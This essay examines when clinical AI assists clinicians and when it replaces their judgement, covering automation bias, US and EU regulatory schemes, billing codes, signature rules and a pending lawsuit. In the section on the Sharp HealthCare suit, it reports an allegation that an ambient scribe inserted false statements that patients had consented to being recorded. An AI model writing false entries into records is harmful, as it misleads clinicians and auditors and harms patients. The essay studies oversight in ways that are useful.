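# When clinical AI stops assisting clinicians and starts replacing their judgement

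## What separates assisting a clinician from replacing one?

Clinical AI is software that takes over part of the work of diagnosing patients, treating them or communicating with them. Some products flag possible disease in medical images. Others use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to draft consultation notes, replies to patients' messages or the summaries patients take home after a hospital stay. A few recommend whether to renew a prescription. The usual safeguard is a clinician who looks at the output and approves it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this arrangement, called "clinician in the loop".

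A clinician's review of the output protects patients only if it can change what happens next. Suppose a woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, writes to her clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The clinic's software drafts a reply saying she can take it for a few days, with food. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners, so the draft is wrong for her. One doctor opens the medication list, sees the apixaban, deletes the advice and suggests paracetamol. Another doctor reads the draft, finds it friendly and sensible, and sends it. Both doctors used the same software and both replies went out under a doctor's name, but only the first doctor decided what the patient should take.

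The first doctor's handling of the draft is assistive use, meaning use in which a clinician forms an independent judgement of the AI output before it affects care. The second doctor's is substitutive use: the AI output in effect decides, whether or not a clinician signs it. Autonomous AI is different again, because its makers or regulators openly intend it to reach a conclusion or act without a clinician checking each case. (American billing codes have their own "assistive", "augmentative" and "autonomous" classes, but these sort services by the work the machine does for the physician, as *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains.)

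The doctor's judgement is independent if it rests on something besides the draft, such as the chart or her own knowledge of the drug, so that she could have reached a different answer from the draft's if the draft were wrong. She does not have to disagree with the draft or write her own reply first. The distinction is hard to see in any one case because it depends on what each doctor would have done with a bad draft. If the patient took no blood thinner, the draft would be right and both doctors would send identical replies.

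A single AI output can assist a clinician's judgement about some errors and replace it for others. A doctor who reads an AI-written discharge summary closely but never opens the record will catch an absurd dose, so the summary is still assisting her there. She will miss a plausible drug that the patient never took, because without the record she is relying on the AI's judgement instead of her own.

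The same contrast appears in five kinds of work where AI drafts or recommends and a clinician signs.

| Workflow | What the software produces | Assistive use | Substitutive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | An ambient scribe records the visit and drafts the note | The clinician compares the draft with what she heard and found | The clinician signs because the note reads well |
| Patient messages | A draft reply | The clinician checks the advice against the chart | The clinician sends it after a glance |
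| Discharge summaries | A draft account of the stay, the medicines and the follow-up | The doctor traces medicines and pending tests back to the record | The doctor signs an account of a stay she knows only from the draft |
| Image reading | A mark, score or proposed finding | The radiologist examines the scan and weighs the finding against it | The radiologist adopts the finding without examining the scan |
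| Prescription renewal | A recommendation to renew or refuse | The prescriber checks dose, interactions and recent tests | The prescriber approves a batch of renewals unread |

These workflows differ in what clinicians can check the output against. A radiologist has the scan in front of her, while a clinician reviewing a consultation note relies on a fading memory of the conversation. Discharge may be the hardest case. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed 64 Reddit threads, mostly from nursing and medical communities. Contributors described knowledge about a patient's readiness to go home as scattered across records, staff, bedside observation and families, while responsibility for the release could fall on one person. The threads are anonymous accounts, and the study did not observe AI-assisted discharge. Still, they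 show why one person's signature, given from one screen, may be a weak check on a summary of many people's work.

### The designed role, the assigned role and the role in practice

People who call a product "assistive" may be describing its design, a hospital's rules for using it, or how staff use it, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

The manufacturer sets a product's designed role by declaring its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which it offers the product. This declaration can matter more than the technology. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that, under EU law, the same underlying model may carry only transparency duties when a hospital uses it for administration, but become a regulated medical device when it produces advice for a particular patient.

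A health system assigns clinical AI a role through its policies, for instance by requiring a doctor to approve every reply the AI drafts. According to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, the institution must also specify who reviews the output, when, with what information, with what power to overturn it and with what documentation. Otherwise the review may satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence much the same. *Beyond Automation* describes such a process as formally human-in-the-loop but "substantively machine-led".

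An AI tool's role in practice depends on what clinicians do with its output, and it can be larger or smaller than policy intends. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which found 35 studies on AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. The typical user in those pilots evidently did not send drafts after only a glance. But clinicians who distrust a clumsy early product may behave differently once its drafts improve.

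Some physicians use AI to which their hospital has assigned no role. Healthmonix, a healthcare analytics company, says in a blog post that two-thirds of physicians use AI daily, mostly through personal accounts. It cites no survey, so the figure deserves caution. But where physicians do use personal accounts, hospitals neither describe that use in their policies nor record it in their logs.

Accountability tends to stay with whoever the policy assigned it to. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, distinguishes between carrying out a task, having the authority to decide, and having to answer for the result. In the ibuprofen case, the software wrote the advice, but the doctor kept formal authority over it and will have to explain any bleed. The review found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error, so how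 the duty to answer for results affects clinicians and patients in practice remains largely undocumented.

### Four conditions for real review

A clinician really reviews a system's output when four conditions hold, any of which can fail. First, she has the time, source information and authority to check the output and refuse it. Second, she knows both the clinical task and the system's limits. Third, she performs the check. Fourth, the check leads her to correct wrong outputs before they reach the patient.

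Clinicians first need the opportunity to catch the software's errors. A doctor who knows her pharmacology and distrusts the software may have forty messages to clear before her first appointment, on a screen that shows the draft without the medication list. A nurse working through the same inbox may have the time and the chart, and notice that the patient takes apixaban, but lack the authority to change medical advice. Atiku and colleagues count this arrangement as workable shared oversight if the nurse has an effective way to reach someone who can act. If the doctor never answers, the error is sent to the patient even though a competent person noticed it.

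A doctor with plenty of time can still fail to check a draft properly if she doesn't know how the software produced it. For example, the software might draft replies from a patient's latest message alone, without the patient's medication list. A doctor who hasn't been told this may assume that it has screened for drug interactions, and carefully check the tone and clarity instead. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may receive new tools with minimal explanation, and advises them to ask for a tool's intended use, tested performance and known limitations.

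A doctor may have the time, chart and training to review a draft properly, but after approving two hundred without finding a serious mistake, she sends the next one after a glance. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, gives almost the same example: after 200 uneventful approvals, a clinician will review the 201st less carefully, and the effect gets worse the more accurate the system generally is. The guide treats this as a predictable result of how attention works rather than a failing of character.

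The underlying tendency is called automation bias, and experiments have measured how often it leads reviewers into error. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, defines it as over-relying on the AI's suggestion and accepting it without enough scrutiny, even when it contradicts other evidence or the clinician's own judgement. Automation bias can therefore also defeat a check that has taken place. A doctor opens the medication list, sees the apixaban, hesitates, and concludes that the software must have allowed for it. She has the opportunity to check, knows about the interaction and looks, but her check has no effect and the wrong advice goes out. A check can also have no effect for mechanical reasons, as when a doctor corrects the reply but the software has already copied the original advice into the chart, where the next clinician will find it.

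The four conditions overlap with a list that Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen published in npj Digital Medicine. According to the summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, they ask for knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* similarly names "reviewability, intervenability and override". These lists mostly describe what a clinician can do. A hospital could provide nearly everything on them before the first message arrives, and a doctor could still press send after a glance. That is why performance and effect are separate conditions. A hospital can inspect opportunity and much of competence in advance, but it can learn about performance and effect only by watching the tool in use.

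Inspecting for poor oversight in advance is still worthwhile. Atiku and colleagues define "oversight asymmetry" as a situation in which a practitioner must verify an output without the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly, and they intend hospitals to look for it before anything goes wrong. They do not combine these three elements into a score, and a serious shortfall in one can be enough. For example, an extra ten minutes will not help a doctor who cannot open the chart. The assessment also depends on the setting, since a doctor may be able to check the same drafting tool's output properly in a quiet practice but not in a crowded one.

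The opportunity to check an AI tool's output can also shrink over time, even if it was adequate at first. In the Reddit threads, contributors said that drafting was faster but they still had to check sources and make corrections. Some suggested that managers may increase workloads in response to the expected saving while that work remains. The AI-specific evidence is slight, since it includes predictions from only two threads. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would turn assistance into replacement without any change to the software or the policy.

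### Levels of automation

Engineers who study how people work with machines dealt with a version of this problem long before clinical AI. The standard reference, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree.

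*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies the model to a routine hospital task, reconciling differing records of a patient's medications. Gathering the medication history counts as acquiring information, finding discrepancies as analysis, and deciding what to do about them as selecting a decision. Updating the list or telling the care team belongs to the fourth function.

In the ibuprofen example, the software takes in the question, interprets it and selects the advice, and the doctor only sends it. Automation is therefore already high on three of the model's four functions. A common mistake about drafting tools is to look only at the last step and conclude that the doctor is in control.

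To check the software's advice, a doctor needs access to the original record. If she checks it only against the software's own summary of the chart, she will miss any drug the summary left out.

Products are still labelled by level of autonomy. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts at level 0, with no autonomy, and matches each level to a form of oversight. At level 2, "advisory", the system makes a recommendation and the clinician actively reviews it before anything happens. The label describes the role the product was designed for, so it stays the same even when a dentist approves recommendations by reflex, without the review that level 2 assumes.

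Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and they judge a design mainly by its consequences for human performance. AHRQ draws a parallel with aviation, where autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s shifted pilots from flying the aircraft to monitoring it. This at first led to new errors, including missed warnings, excessive trust and the loss of manual skill, and the industry needed research, redesign and training to reduce them. A doctor who moves from writing replies to approving them has likewise changed jobs, and being good at writing replies does not guarantee that she will be good at reviewing them.

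### Approval before, review after, and governing the system

When a clinician steps in matters as much as how much of the work is automated. In Healthmonix's report from a May 2026 conference, Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego, describes three arrangements. A clinician "in the loop" verifies the AI's suggestion before acting. A clinician "on the loop" reviews after the AI has acted within set bounds. In the third, which Singh calls agentic, people set guardrails and govern the system without looking at each transaction.

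In the first arrangement, a doctor approves each reply to a patient's message. In the second, replies go out automatically and a doctor reads them that evening. In the third, the clinic decides which questions the software may answer, tracks complaints and errors, and switches it off if they rise. In the second and third arrangements, replies reach patients before any clinician has judged them. This is autonomous AI if the clinic openly says it works this way and the product's maker designed it for such use. Evening review may prevent the next error, and it may still help this patient if she has not yet bought the ibuprofen.

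*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact only when staff can readily reverse the actions, the volume is too high for individual approval, and the clinic can reliably spot anomalies before they do harm. Its illustrative scheme requires a clinician's attestation for drafted patient messages and explicit approval for every medication-list change and every order, but makes approval optional for routing a message to the right queue. The guide argues that risk depends on the delay between an action and its discovery, rather than rising steadily with autonomy. An administrative agent that submits errors to an outside insurer can therefore be dangerous even if it never handles prescriptions.

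Health systems already use tools of this more autonomous kind. According to Healthmonix, UC San Diego began using AI-led calls to prepare patients for colonoscopy in December 2025 and had passed 4,000 calls by May, while missed appointments fell from 10–15 per cent to about 6 per cent. These operational results are encouraging, but they do not include how often patients were given wrong instructions, which one would want to know before deciding how much human review the calls need.

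A clinician who approves each case separately can miss harms that are visible only across many cases. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call human-in-the-loop oversight more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection. They argue that clinicians work under constraints that rule out serious questioning of the output, and that oversight built around a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. For example, if a drafting tool gives one group of patients slightly less cautious advice, every reply may look acceptable by itself. The pattern will appear only when someone compares thousands of replies, which even a conscientious doctor cannot do from her inbox.

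A clinic whose doctors only glance at AI-drafted messages before sending them may be worse off than one that has openly stopped requiring doctors to approve each message. The first clinic relies on its doctors to catch errors before messages go out, so it has little reason to pay anyone to read the sent messages in the evening or to track their error rate.

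## How do regulators and billing rules draw the line?

Four schemes for classifying clinical AI sort products by their output, their intended use or the role their designers give the clinician, so a product keeps its category even when clinicians stop reading what it produces. The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies AI services for billing, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which decision-support software counts as a medical device. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that evaluates health technology, has published a scale of autonomy levels.

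### Billing codes

American physicians bill for their work with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Appendix S sets out how applicants for a new code should describe a service that uses AI. CPT had one AI code in 2021. By June 2026 its editorial panel had accepted 43, in fields from cardiology to insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

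The panel revised the appendix in May 2026. The new definitions rely on derived parameters, which are numbers or categories, such as scores or classifications, that the software works out from its input. Assistive software derives no parameter and draws no conclusion. Augmentative software derives a parameter that must differ in kind from the input, so adding or averaging measurements is not enough. A note that a result is "suggestive of" heart failure can still be assistive, while a heart failure risk score is augmentative. Autonomous software also interprets what it has derived. The table compares the revised text, the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, with the previous edition, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025).

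| Class | What the software does (2026) | Physician's work, 2025 edition | Physician's work, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Presents relevant data, with no derived parameter and no conclusion | Interprets the output and reports | Interprets the output and reports |
| Augmentative | Derives a clinically meaningful parameter | Interprets the output and reports | May or may not interact with the software as it runs; existing codes typically cover the rest |
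| Autonomous, Level I | Recommends a definitive diagnosis or specific treatment | Must act to implement the options, and can contest them | Uses judgement to implement or reject the recommendation |
| Autonomous, Level II | Recommends treatment and prepares to act | Can override after an alert | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens |
| Autonomous, Level III | Starts treatment by itself | Must take the initiative to contest | Oversees and reviews performance; the action continues unless she intervenes |

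The largest change in the physician's work is for augmentative software. The 2025 edition stated that a physician must interpret the output and report on it, and the revised definition omits that sentence. The appendix assumes that physicians will usually weigh a risk score as part of another service with its own code, such as a consultation, so the omission doesn't imply that they may ignore the score. But hospitals and insurers can no longer infer from the augmentative label that a physician has to interpret the result. The AMA says physicians had asked for guidance on when they must interpret an output and when it can stand alone. For augmentative software, the new wording is less clear on this than the old.

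Level III changed in the opposite direction. Previously the physician had to act only if she wanted to contest what the software had done. Now she also has to oversee its performance, typically over many interventions, to check whether patients are reaching their treatment goals.

"Autonomous" is a confusing name for Level I because a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation. It means that the software gets from input to output without help. A Level I product may well be in assistive use if the physician weighs each recommendation, and a product the AMA calls assistive may be in substitutive use if she signs whatever it marks.

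The AMA takes some account of how outputs are used in practice. In Appendix S, it bases the class on the output and its role in clinical care, and it asks applicants to document that an augmentative output contributes to patient management. But this test can't separate good use from bad, because a risk score that physicians follow blindly contributes to patient management at least as much as one they think about.

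### The four US criteria

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software qualifies if its intended use meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
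3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current edition is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one dated 6 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the current edition in full.

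The fourth criterion comes closest to the idea of assistive use. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the developer state who should use the software and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what the software does not know about this patient, such as a missing test result. Developers may find another way to enable independent review, and some may need to run usability tests to see whether they have succeeded. Because too much information can also defeat a reviewer, the FDA wants the details that matter most for the decision to come first. (Separate transparency duties apply to health record software.)

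Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program counts as a device can depend on what it discloses. Each program ranks drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out which studies best match the patient, so it meets the fourth criterion. The depression program does not make the full reports available or identify the closest matches, so the FDA treats it as a device. The distinction rests entirely on what the doctor could look up, so the cancer program does not become a device just because a doctor prescribes its top-ranked drug without opening any of the studies.

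Of the four conditions for real review, the criterion partly covers the opportunity to check (the source information) and competence (knowing the system's limits). It does not cover whether the doctor performs the check or whether the check corrects anything.

The guidance also relaxes the FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the agency held that such software fails the third criterion, because a specific output directs the clinician instead of supporting her. Lawyers disagree about what changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) holds that the FDA has kept its interpretation and merely chosen not to enforce it. The guidance's text supports Covington's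 reading, since a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. Under what it calls "enforcement discretion", the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

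There is some reason to regret the change, because a list of options makes the doctor choose, at least formally, while she can accept a single recommendation with one click. But she can click on the top item of a list just as thoughtlessly, and padding a list with inferior drugs to satisfy a regulator hardly improves anyone's judgement. A more serious weakness in the new policy is that the FDA does not say how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

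Urgency used to count against software under the third criterion as well. The FDA has moved it to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The edition of 6 January left some of the old wording under the third criterion. Two days later, National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed this out and suggested that it might be an oversight. The edition of 29 January deleted the leftover wording.

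The practical effect is small, since urgent software remains a device either way. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but its examples give some idea of what it means. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can receive enforcement discretion, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it accounts for the urgency of the decision but not the clinician's workload. Whether a patient on apixaban can take ibuprofen is rarely an emergency, so a program that advises on it would not fail on grounds of urgency. But a doctor with forty messages to clear before her first appointment still has no time to review the advice.

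The guidance keeps a short passage on automation bias, also under the fourth criterion. It distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to. The FDA says urgency makes the bias worse, and it considers both urgency and the level of automation when it decides whether software allows independent review. Cooley objects that the agency still supports its concern with only one article, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The paper's age matters less than its subject. It covers decision support in time-critical systems, so it offers little evidence about how doctors treat a routine draft after reviewing many others.

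The FDA's guidance covers some workflows in which clinicians sign AI drafts more clearly than others. It lists software that gathers care instructions and medication needs for discharge papers as an example of a non-device, provided the software also meets the fourth criterion. Covington finds the agency's position unclear for documentation tools in general and notes that the guidance does not directly address AI-generated prescription renewals.

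### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it already regulates as high-risk, whereas the FDA's criteria exempt software from regulation if a clinician can review its advice. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of these devices.

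The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults
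- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Nearly every item describes something the overseer must be able to do. The item on automation bias is a partial exception, since awareness is a state of mind, but a doctor can be fully aware of the bias and still approve the next draft after a glance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the provision for a different reason, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a hospital, that context includes inbox length and the number of staff on duty, which manufacturers do not control.

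Article 14 requires people to verify a system's output in only one case, when the system identifies people remotely from biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The legislators could have required similar verification of each output from medical devices, but did not.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

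None of these duties applies in medicine yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

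The postponement may last longer for some products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that a system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A private clinic could therefore buy an imaging tool in early 2028 and use it for years outside Article 14. The Commission may also narrow some of the Act's requirements where device law protects patients equally well. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for those decisions, so manufacturers do not yet know exactly which duties they will face.

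### PHTI's four levels

PHTI published its levels after a workshop in November 2025 with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. It ranks tools by the degree of human oversight and illustrates the ranking with treatment for high blood pressure:

- **Level 1, assistive:** a device displays blood pressure trends, and the clinician decides whether to change the medication.
- **Level 2, semi-autonomous:** the AI recommends a change, and the clinician must approve it.
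- **Level 3, supervised autonomy:** the AI tells patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only if a reading crosses a safety threshold.
- **Level 4, full autonomy:** the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight.

PHTI places most existing products at Levels 1 and 2 and calls Level 4 hypothetical for prescribing. (In diagnosis, the 2025 edition of Appendix S already gave a retinal imaging code as its example of an autonomous service.)

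Of the four schemes, this one refers most directly to what the clinician does. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for patients because a clinician no longer has to approve each dose, so a wrong one can reach the patient unseen. But if a doctor at Level 2 approves every recommended dose by reflex, patients receive the doses the algorithm chose, much as they would at Level 3, and possibly without Level 3's safety threshold for calling in a clinician.

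Workshop participants wanted evidence on whether the full workflow, including human oversight, improves outcomes, rather than evidence on the model alone. A trial of the full workflow would capture the effect of doctors reflexively approving the model's output at participating clinics, but it could not show how doctors elsewhere behave two years later.

### One radiology product under each scheme

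A radiologist examines a scan and dictates her findings. Software reads the findings, but not the scan, and drafts the summary that closes her report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation taken from clinical guidelines. She then reviews the draft, edits it and signs.

| Scheme | Likely category | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AMA, Appendix S | Autonomous, Level I | If the software only reworded her conclusions, it would no longer fit Level I |
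| FDA | A device on which the agency does not intend to enforce the rules | If the software analysed the scan, the FDA would regulate it |
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk, with oversight duties from August 2028 | If the maker intended it only for administrative work, it might not be a medical device |
| PHTI | Level 2, semi-autonomous | If the report went out without her approval, it would move to Level 3 or 4 |

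The FDA's position is the most certain, because the agency uses almost exactly this product as an example of enforcement discretion. That discretion applies if the recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one and rests on well-understood and accepted sources, and if a health professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft. Urgency would change the result. The FDA intends to regulate, as a device, software that uses a radiologist's reported findings on a suspected stroke to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre.

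Appendix S does not mention such a product, so its billing category is a matter of interpretation. The software draws a diagnostic conclusion, which rules out the assistive and augmentative categories. If it also derives a category from the findings, such as a risk class for a nodule, and a physician must accept or reject its recommendation, Level I of Appendix S fits best. PHTI wrote its levels for prescribing, so applying its Level 2 to this software is an analogy.

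The same product is thus "autonomous" to the AMA, which writes the billing codes, "semi-autonomous" on PHTI's ladder, not actively regulated by the FDA, and probably high-risk in the EU. These labels are compatible because the AMA describes what the software concludes, PHTI describes who has to approve the result, the FDA decides whether to regulate the software, and the EU sets duties for its maker and users.

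Suppose a radiologist reports a small lung nodule in a man who was treated for cancer two years ago. The software recommends a repeat scan in twelve months, following a guideline for people who have never had cancer. One radiologist remembers his history and changes the recommendation. Another signs it because the paragraph reads well and matches her findings, so the man may wait a year for a scan he needs much sooner. Every entry in the table is the same for both radiologists.

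### Why the categories stop at the product

Regulators ignore the difference between the two radiologists because they authorise products and do not supervise each clinician's conduct. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance does not regulate clinical practice. The Cures Act requires the agency to consider what software is for. The EU's amending law takes a similar approach to defining which AI components serve safety, and the official text on EUR-Lex lets the provider specify the intended purpose.

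This is a sensible way to decide which products may be sold. A regulator has to decide before most of the use takes place, and its decision has to apply to every hospital that buys the product. A category that depended on how clinicians behaved would change from ward to ward and month to month.

Regulators could still do more through product design. Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use. Since the Act warns of over-reliance, one could argue that approving drafts unread is foreseeable and that providers should design against it. They could, for example, show the patient's cancer history beside the recommendation. The article does not spell this out, and enforcement for medical devices is almost two years away.

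Some laws apply differently depending on whether a person reviewed a particular output, so they give the clinician's signature a legal weight that the product categories do not. Otherwise, finding out whether clinicians read what they sign is mainly up to their employers.

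## What does a clinician's signature certify?

A doctor's signature on a clinical document can mean that she wrote the text, that she read it, that she agrees with it, or that she accepts liability if it is wrong. When she writes a note herself, all four are normally true, so nobody needs to ask which one the signature means. When AI drafts the text, some can be true without the others. The doctor who sent the ibuprofen advice did not write it. She only glanced at it, and she agreed with it in the sense that nothing struck her as wrong, but she still has to answer for it.

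Of the things a signature could certify, agreement with the AI's draft comes closest to assistive use. But a doctor can sincerely agree with a draft without having checked its facts, and her signature does not show what she based her agreement on.

### How record systems merge the four meanings

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, can refuse to pay for care if the record lacks the clinician's signature. *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Because of the "or", a doctor who has checked every line of a note and one who merely knows it exists can make the same mark. For electronic signatures, the fact sheet specifies only that the person whose name appears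 accepts responsibility for the authenticity of the information.

Insurers also treat different words as equivalent. Humana, a large US insurer, accepts electronic signatures that begin "Approved by", "Completed by", "Finalized by" or "Validated by", among other phrases, even though completing a note and validating it are different acts. Signing the note also takes it off the doctor's list of unfinished work. If she has only skimmed the draft, she usually has no button for saying so, and leaving the note unsigned puts the payment at risk.

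*Medicare Medical Records*, from the Medicare contractor CSSC Operations, lists "Signed but not read" among the unacceptable forms of signature. The rule is presumably meant to make doctors read their notes, but a contractor who sees only the signed record can't tell that a doctor didn't read it unless the doctor admits it.

CMS has extended its existing rules for human scribes to cover AI. A physician's signature on a scribe's note affirms that the note adequately documents the care, according to *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, guidance from another contractor, Noridian. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that CMS updated its fact sheet in July 2025 to require a clinician's signature on entries transcribed by another person or by AI.

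The comparison with scribes is reasonable for pure transcription. But in CGS (2012), which is older contractor guidance, a scribe writes down what the physician dictates and does, without acting independently. An ambient scribe selects what to include from a conversation and how to word it, so the doctor has more to check than in a transcript of her own dictation. Under the 2024 fact sheet, physicians also need not document who transcribed an entry. If hospitals apply that to AI, a later reader of the chart may not know that there was a draft to check.

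### Signing for a trainee's work

Medicine has long allowed one person to sign for another's work, and Medicare has rules for what the signer must do to be paid for it. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) may examine the patient and write the note, while a senior physician supervises and bills. *E/M Weekly Tip* (2020), from the Medicare contractor Palmetto GBA, requires the senior physician to document that she performed the service herself or was physically present for its key parts, and that she took part in managing the patient.

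Instead of rewriting a resident's note, a supervising physician can add an attestation, a signed account of what she did. But AAPC, a US organisation for medical coders, reports that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, rejected the words "Agree with above" followed by a signature, because they do not show whether the physician was present, evaluated the patient or had any part in the plan. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, gives examples that Medicare would accept. In one, the physician writes that she saw the patient and agrees with the resident's note, except that the patient's legs are now weaker.

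CMS wrote these examples for billing in the early 2000s and has since relaxed some of its documentation rules, but their logic still suits AI drafts. They let a physician adopt text she did not write if she adds something about her own contact with the patient. For the ibuprofen reply, an equivalent attestation would be "Checked medication list, patient takes apixaban." A doctor could write that falsely, but because it describes a specific act, the hospital could compare it with the audit log, which records what each user opened, changed and signed, and when.

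Signing for software also differs from signing for a resident, who has met the patient and can tell her supervisor which part of the history she was unsure about. An AI draft may read just as smoothly where it is wrong. A physician therefore needs to check the draft more than she would check the work of a resident she knows well, although she may be inclined to check it less.

Attestations can also become automatic. Many record systems let doctors insert a stored phrase, called a macro, with a keystroke. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians* allows the senior physician to use a macro only if she or the resident also adds information specific to that patient. This requirement worked as a test of human involvement because writing about a particular patient took some effort. A language model can write text like this in seconds, so it is no longer good evidence that a person took part.

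CMS's *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students* (2018) lets a teaching physician verify a medical student's notes instead of writing her own. The 2024 fact sheet describes this duty as "review and verify (sign and date)", which suggests that claims reviewers expect no proof of verification beyond the signature and date.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

A proposed class action in California alleges that AI-drafted notes contained false statements about what clinicians had done. Jose Saucedo, a patient, sued the San Diego health system Sharp HealthCare in late November 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, he claims that a Sharp clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent, using an ambient scribe made by Abridge, and that he learned of it by reading his medical notes. KPBS (2025), a San Diego public broadcaster,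 reported that the suit also alleges the software automatically inserted statements into charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when the patient said this never happened.

Sharp has not answered the allegations publicly. According to ArcaMax, it said that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation. Saucedo wants damages and a correction to his medical record. In May 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the case in terms of its allegations, alongside a similar suit, Stewart v. Kurien. No court is known to have decided whether the consent statements were false or how they got into the charts.

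If the allegation is true, the clinician could have caught the error without opening the chart or knowing any pharmacology, because she knew whether she had asked the patient for permission. She might have missed the sentence because she didn't read the note, took it for standard wording, or assumed that a receptionist had asked. The software may also have added the sentence after she signed, in which case her signature would cover text she never saw. The reported allegations do not show which of these happened.

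A false record of consent is unusually hard for a hospital to discover. To check whether its clinicians were asking permission, a hospital would probably count the charts that document consent. If software inserted a consent statement into every chart, the count would show perfect compliance. The record would also contradict any patient who remembered not being asked.

### Does responsibility make doctors check?

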